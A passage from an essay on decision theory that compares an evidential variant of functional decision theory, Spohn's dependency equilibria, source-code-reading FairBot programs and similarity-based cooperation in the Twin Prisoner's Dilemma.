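The evidential version of FDT avoids some of the mistakes of ordinary evidential decision theory. *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma* reports Scott Garrabrant's suggestion that decision theories differ in three independent ways: whether the agent conditions or uses counterfactuals, whether she takes her observations into account when evaluating her options, and whether she regards herself as a physical thing or as an algorithm. The evidential version conditions, as ordinary evidential decision theory does, but it ignores observations when evaluating options and treats the agent as an algorithm.

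Ignoring observations solves the termite letter problem. Decision theorists call this problem *XOR blackmail* because the predictor writes only if exactly one of two conditions holds. An ordinary evidential decision theorist takes the letter as given and pays, even if she knows her own mind perfectly and already knows that she will pay.

The evidential version calculates Ann's expected loss without conditioning on the letter's arrival. Suppose her house has a 1% chance of termites. Before any letter arrives, what her function would return on receiving one is unrelated to whether she has termites, so their probability is 1% either way. If the function returns "pay", the predictor sends a letter whenever the house has no termites, and the expected loss is 0.01 × $1,000,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $10,990. If it returns "refuse", the expected loss is $10,000, all from termites. Ann therefore refuses,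 as she does under the standard version of FDT.

Treating the agent as an algorithm solves what Yudkowsky and Soares call the cosmic ray problem. An agent can take $1 or $100. Very rarely, a cosmic ray reverses her choice, and she then needs a $1,000 check-up. If an evidential decision theorist almost always takes the $1, then taking the $100 is a sign that a ray has hit her, so she keeps taking the $1. The evidential version of FDT conditions on the output of a function, which no ray can change, so it recommends the $100. It also lets the agent smoke in the smoking lesion problem, because the lesion determines which of two functions controls her act but not what either function returns.

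The troll bridge, where the agent can prove that crossing leads to an explosion, is more of a problem. An agent who conditions on her choice relies on this proof and doesn't cross. An agent who intervenes on her choice holds the consistency of her system fixed, because her choice doesn't affect it, and crosses safely. *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma* describes the case as a logical version of the smoking lesion, in which crossing is a symptom of inconsistency, not its cause. Ignoring observations doesn't help, because the agent hasn't observed anything. The post accepts that most people think the intervening agent gets this case right, though its author is unsure what to conclude from it.

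Ann can also lose her correlation with Bob by learning too much about herself. Suppose both functions again start with a common subroutine and follow its recommendation with probability 0.9. As Ann becomes more confident that the subroutine recommends cooperation, her own choice has less bearing on Bob's:

| Ann's confidence that the subroutine recommends cooperation | *r*<sub>C</sub> | *r*<sub>D</sub> | Difference |
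|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8200 | 0.1800 | 0.6400 |
| 0.9 | 0.8902 | 0.5000 | 0.3902 |
| 0.99 | 0.8991 | 0.8333 | 0.0658 |
| 0.999 | 0.8999 | 0.8929 | 0.0071 |
| 0.9999 | 0.9000 | 0.8993 | 0.0007 |
| 1 | 0.9000 | 0.9000 | 0 |

She cooperates in the first four rows and defects in the last two. If she knows what the subroutine recommends, she attributes any departure from it to her own errors, which are no evidence about Bob's. This is called *screening off*, and the post's case for conditioning assumes that it doesn't happen. Ann could avoid it by using the probabilities she had before she worked out the subroutine's output, but then she needs a rule for which logical facts to ignore. She has to ignore enough of them to preserve the correlation, but not so many that she loses useful knowledge about Bob.

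### Dependency equilibria

Conditioning alone doesn't determine which probabilities Ann and Bob should use. Spohn (2007), in *Dependency Equilibria*, requires each player's choice to be the best one given a joint distribution that covers both players. Such a distribution gives a probability to each pair of acts. It is a *dependency equilibrium* if every act that a player might perform has at least as high a conditional expected utility as any alternative. For Ann, this means that

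$$E(U \mid a) \ge E(U \mid a')$$

for every act *a* with a positive probability and every alternative *a*′. Bob's acts must meet the same condition with his utilities.

In a Nash equilibrium, the standard solution in game theory, a player compares her acts while holding the other player's probabilities fixed. Robert Aumann proposed a *correlated equilibrium*, in which a random draw selects a pair of acts, each player learns only her own act, and neither can gain by choosing a different one. The acts can be correlated, but a player considering a different act still holds the other's probabilities fixed. Mutual defection is therefore the only correlated equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma, just as it is the only Nash equilibrium.

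Spohn finds many more dependency equilibria. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, there is a family of them in which each player cooperates with probability *x*, where *x* can be any number from 0 to 1. Given that Ann cooperates, Bob cooperates with probability (1 + *x*)/2, and given that she defects, he cooperates with probability *x*/2. Her expected payoff is therefore 1 + *x* whether she cooperates or defects. Both players always defect when *x* is 0 and always cooperate when *x* is 1. No other dependency equilibrium is better for either player than mutual cooperation.

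A dependency equilibrium doesn't require the players to be alike. Spohn proves that any pair of definite acts is a dependency equilibrium if both players do at least as well from it as from some Nash equilibrium. Mutual cooperation therefore qualifies for Ann and Bob whenever *k* is at most $999,000. Spohn contrasts this with the "mirror principle", which holds that people in the same situation act in the same way. That principle is hard to apply to unequal players, and he points out that both mutual defection and mutual cooperation satisfy it. But his own account also permits mutual defection, because every Nash equilibrium is a dependency equilibrium.

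If Ann is certain to cooperate, the probabilities conditional on her defecting are undefined. Spohn handles this with a sequence of distributions that approach the equilibrium, each giving every pair of acts a positive probability. Suppose the probability that both players defect is 0.001, and the probability of each mismatched pair is 0.000001. Given that Ann defects, Bob almost certainly defects too, so cooperating is better for her. If each player instead defects with probability 0.001 independently of the other, Bob almost certainly cooperates when she defects, so defecting is better. Both kinds of distribution approach certain cooperation as the small probabilities shrink. Spohn's definition requires only that some suitable sequence exists. It doesn't determine which sequence describes Ann and Bob, so it leaves open what Bob would do if Ann defected, which is what she wanted to know.

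Spohn initially put the idea aside because he doubted that it made sense. Ann's choice seems to depend on Bob's and his on hers, which looks like a causal loop. He answers that a common cause could produce the correlation. Each player's choice results from her decision situation, including her beliefs and desires, and something might have caused both situations. He adds that the players are free to break this connection, in which case they defect. An agent who follows FDT's formula breaks the connection whenever she sets her own variable, so his defence works only for agents who condition on their own choice.

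### Programs that read each other's source code

Ann doesn't need to rely on any resemblance if Bob's program can read hers. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz et al., 2014) considers games between programs that receive each other's source code. One such program, FairBot, searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects.

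Suppose Ann and Bob each submit a program of this kind. Write *A* for "Ann's program cooperates", *B* for "Bob's program cooperates" and □ for "has a proof". The source code then guarantees that *A* is true exactly when □*B* is, and that *B* is true exactly when □*A* is. If the programs can search through proofs of any length, they cooperate:

1. Suppose "*A* and *B*" has a proof. Then *A* has a proof and so does *B*.
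2. Ann's program finds the proof of *B* and cooperates, so *A* is true.
3. Bob's program finds the proof of *A* and cooperates, so *B* is true.
4. Therefore, if "*A* and *B*" has a proof, it is true. The proof system can establish this from the two source codes.
5. By Löb's theorem, "*A* and *B*" has a proof. Both programs find what they are looking for and cooperate.

The spurious proofs described earlier also rely on Löb's theorem, but here each program acts on a proof of what the other will really do.

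The two choices can be linked even if the programs compute different functions. Suppose Bob adds his ten-times rule, so that his program cooperates only if mutual cooperation pays at least ten times as much as mutual defection and the program finds a proof that Ann's will cooperate. With payoffs of $1,000,000 and $1,000, the extra condition is easy to check and the argument works as before. With payoffs of $3 and $1, Bob's program defects. Ann's then defects too, because a system that proves only truths can't prove that Bob's will cooperate. The programs can also be in different languages, or use different proof systems as long as both systems include one in which the argument works.

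When Ann decides which program to submit, she can compute what Bob's program would do with each one, so she doesn't need to imagine her function returning something it doesn't return. If Bob has submitted a FairBot, she can't get $1,001,000, because his program cooperates only if hers provably does. The most she can get is $1,000,000, so she has no reason to replace her own FairBot. Bob has no reason to replace his either, as long as *k* is below $999,000.

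This requires much more knowledge than Ann and Bob have in the original dilemma. Each program must have the other's exact source code, and if one program cooperates only 99% of the time, the other can't prove that it will cooperate. Real programs must also stop searching for a proof at some point, so the argument has to be adapted to proofs of limited length. FairBot also gives up $1,000 each time it plays a program that always cooperates, because it cooperates in return. Barasz and colleagues also describe PrudentBot, which defects against such programs but cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself.

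The outcome also depends on which programs the players submit. If Bob submits one that always defects, Ann can do no better than to submit one too, so mutual defection is still an equilibrium. The proof does not show that Ann's choice of program depends on Bob's.

### Seeing how similar the other player is

Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, replace the source code with a single number that indicates how similar the two players' policies are. Each player submits a policy, which is a rule for choosing an act after observing that number. With a suitable measure of similarity, this allows the same cooperative outcomes as letting the players read each other's source code. The work is about machine-learning agents, and the experiments show that simple training methods can produce cooperation.

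In an invented example, Ann and Bob each choose a threshold, and each cooperates if the observed difference between them is no greater than their own threshold. The observed difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus a random error, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If both choose a threshold of 1, the gap is 0 and the observed difference never exceeds 1, so both always cooperate.

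Suppose Ann lowers her threshold to 0.9 in the hope of exploiting Bob. The gap is now 0.1. Ann cooperates only if the error is at most 0.8, while Bob cooperates if it is at most 0.9. Both cooperate with probability 0.8, Ann exploits Bob with probability 0.1, and both defect with probability 0.1. Her expected payoff is

$$0.8 \times 1{,}000{,}000 + 0.1 \times 1{,}001{,}000 + 0.1 \times 1{,}000 = 900{,}200$$

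dollars, which is $99,800 less than she had before. Lowering the threshold makes Bob more likely to defect as well, because he observes a larger difference. Raising it doesn't help her either. At 1.1, she always cooperates but Bob defects a tenth of the time.

Small differences between the players no longer prevent cooperation. If Ann's threshold is 1 and Bob's is 0.99, both still cooperate 98% of the time. Bob's distaste for cooperating matters only if it gives him a reason to change his threshold. For each 0.01 by which he lowers it from 1, up to a total of 0.5, he gives up a 2% chance of mutual cooperation for a 1% chance of exploiting Ann and a 1% chance of mutual defection. This is worthwhile only if *k* exceeds $499,000. The cut-off is lower than the $999,000 for a perfect link because this measure lets him exploit Ann some of the time.

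The payoffs matter too. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player who lowers her threshold slightly breaks exactly even, and she would gain if the reward for exploiting a cooperator were larger than 5. A measure that responded more sharply to small differences could restore cooperation, but it would also make cooperation more likely to fail when the players differ by accident.

Ann and Bob must both be able to trust the number and commit to their policies before they see it. In the original dilemma, they sit in separate rooms and have no such number, so adding one changes the game. It gives each player's act a causal connection to the other's policy, which even a causal decision theorist would take into account. There are also many equilibria, because Ann and Bob could both choose the same threshold anywhere between 0 and 1, and the chance that they cooperate equals that threshold. If Bob's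 threshold is below 0, he always defects, and Ann gains nothing by choosing a higher one.
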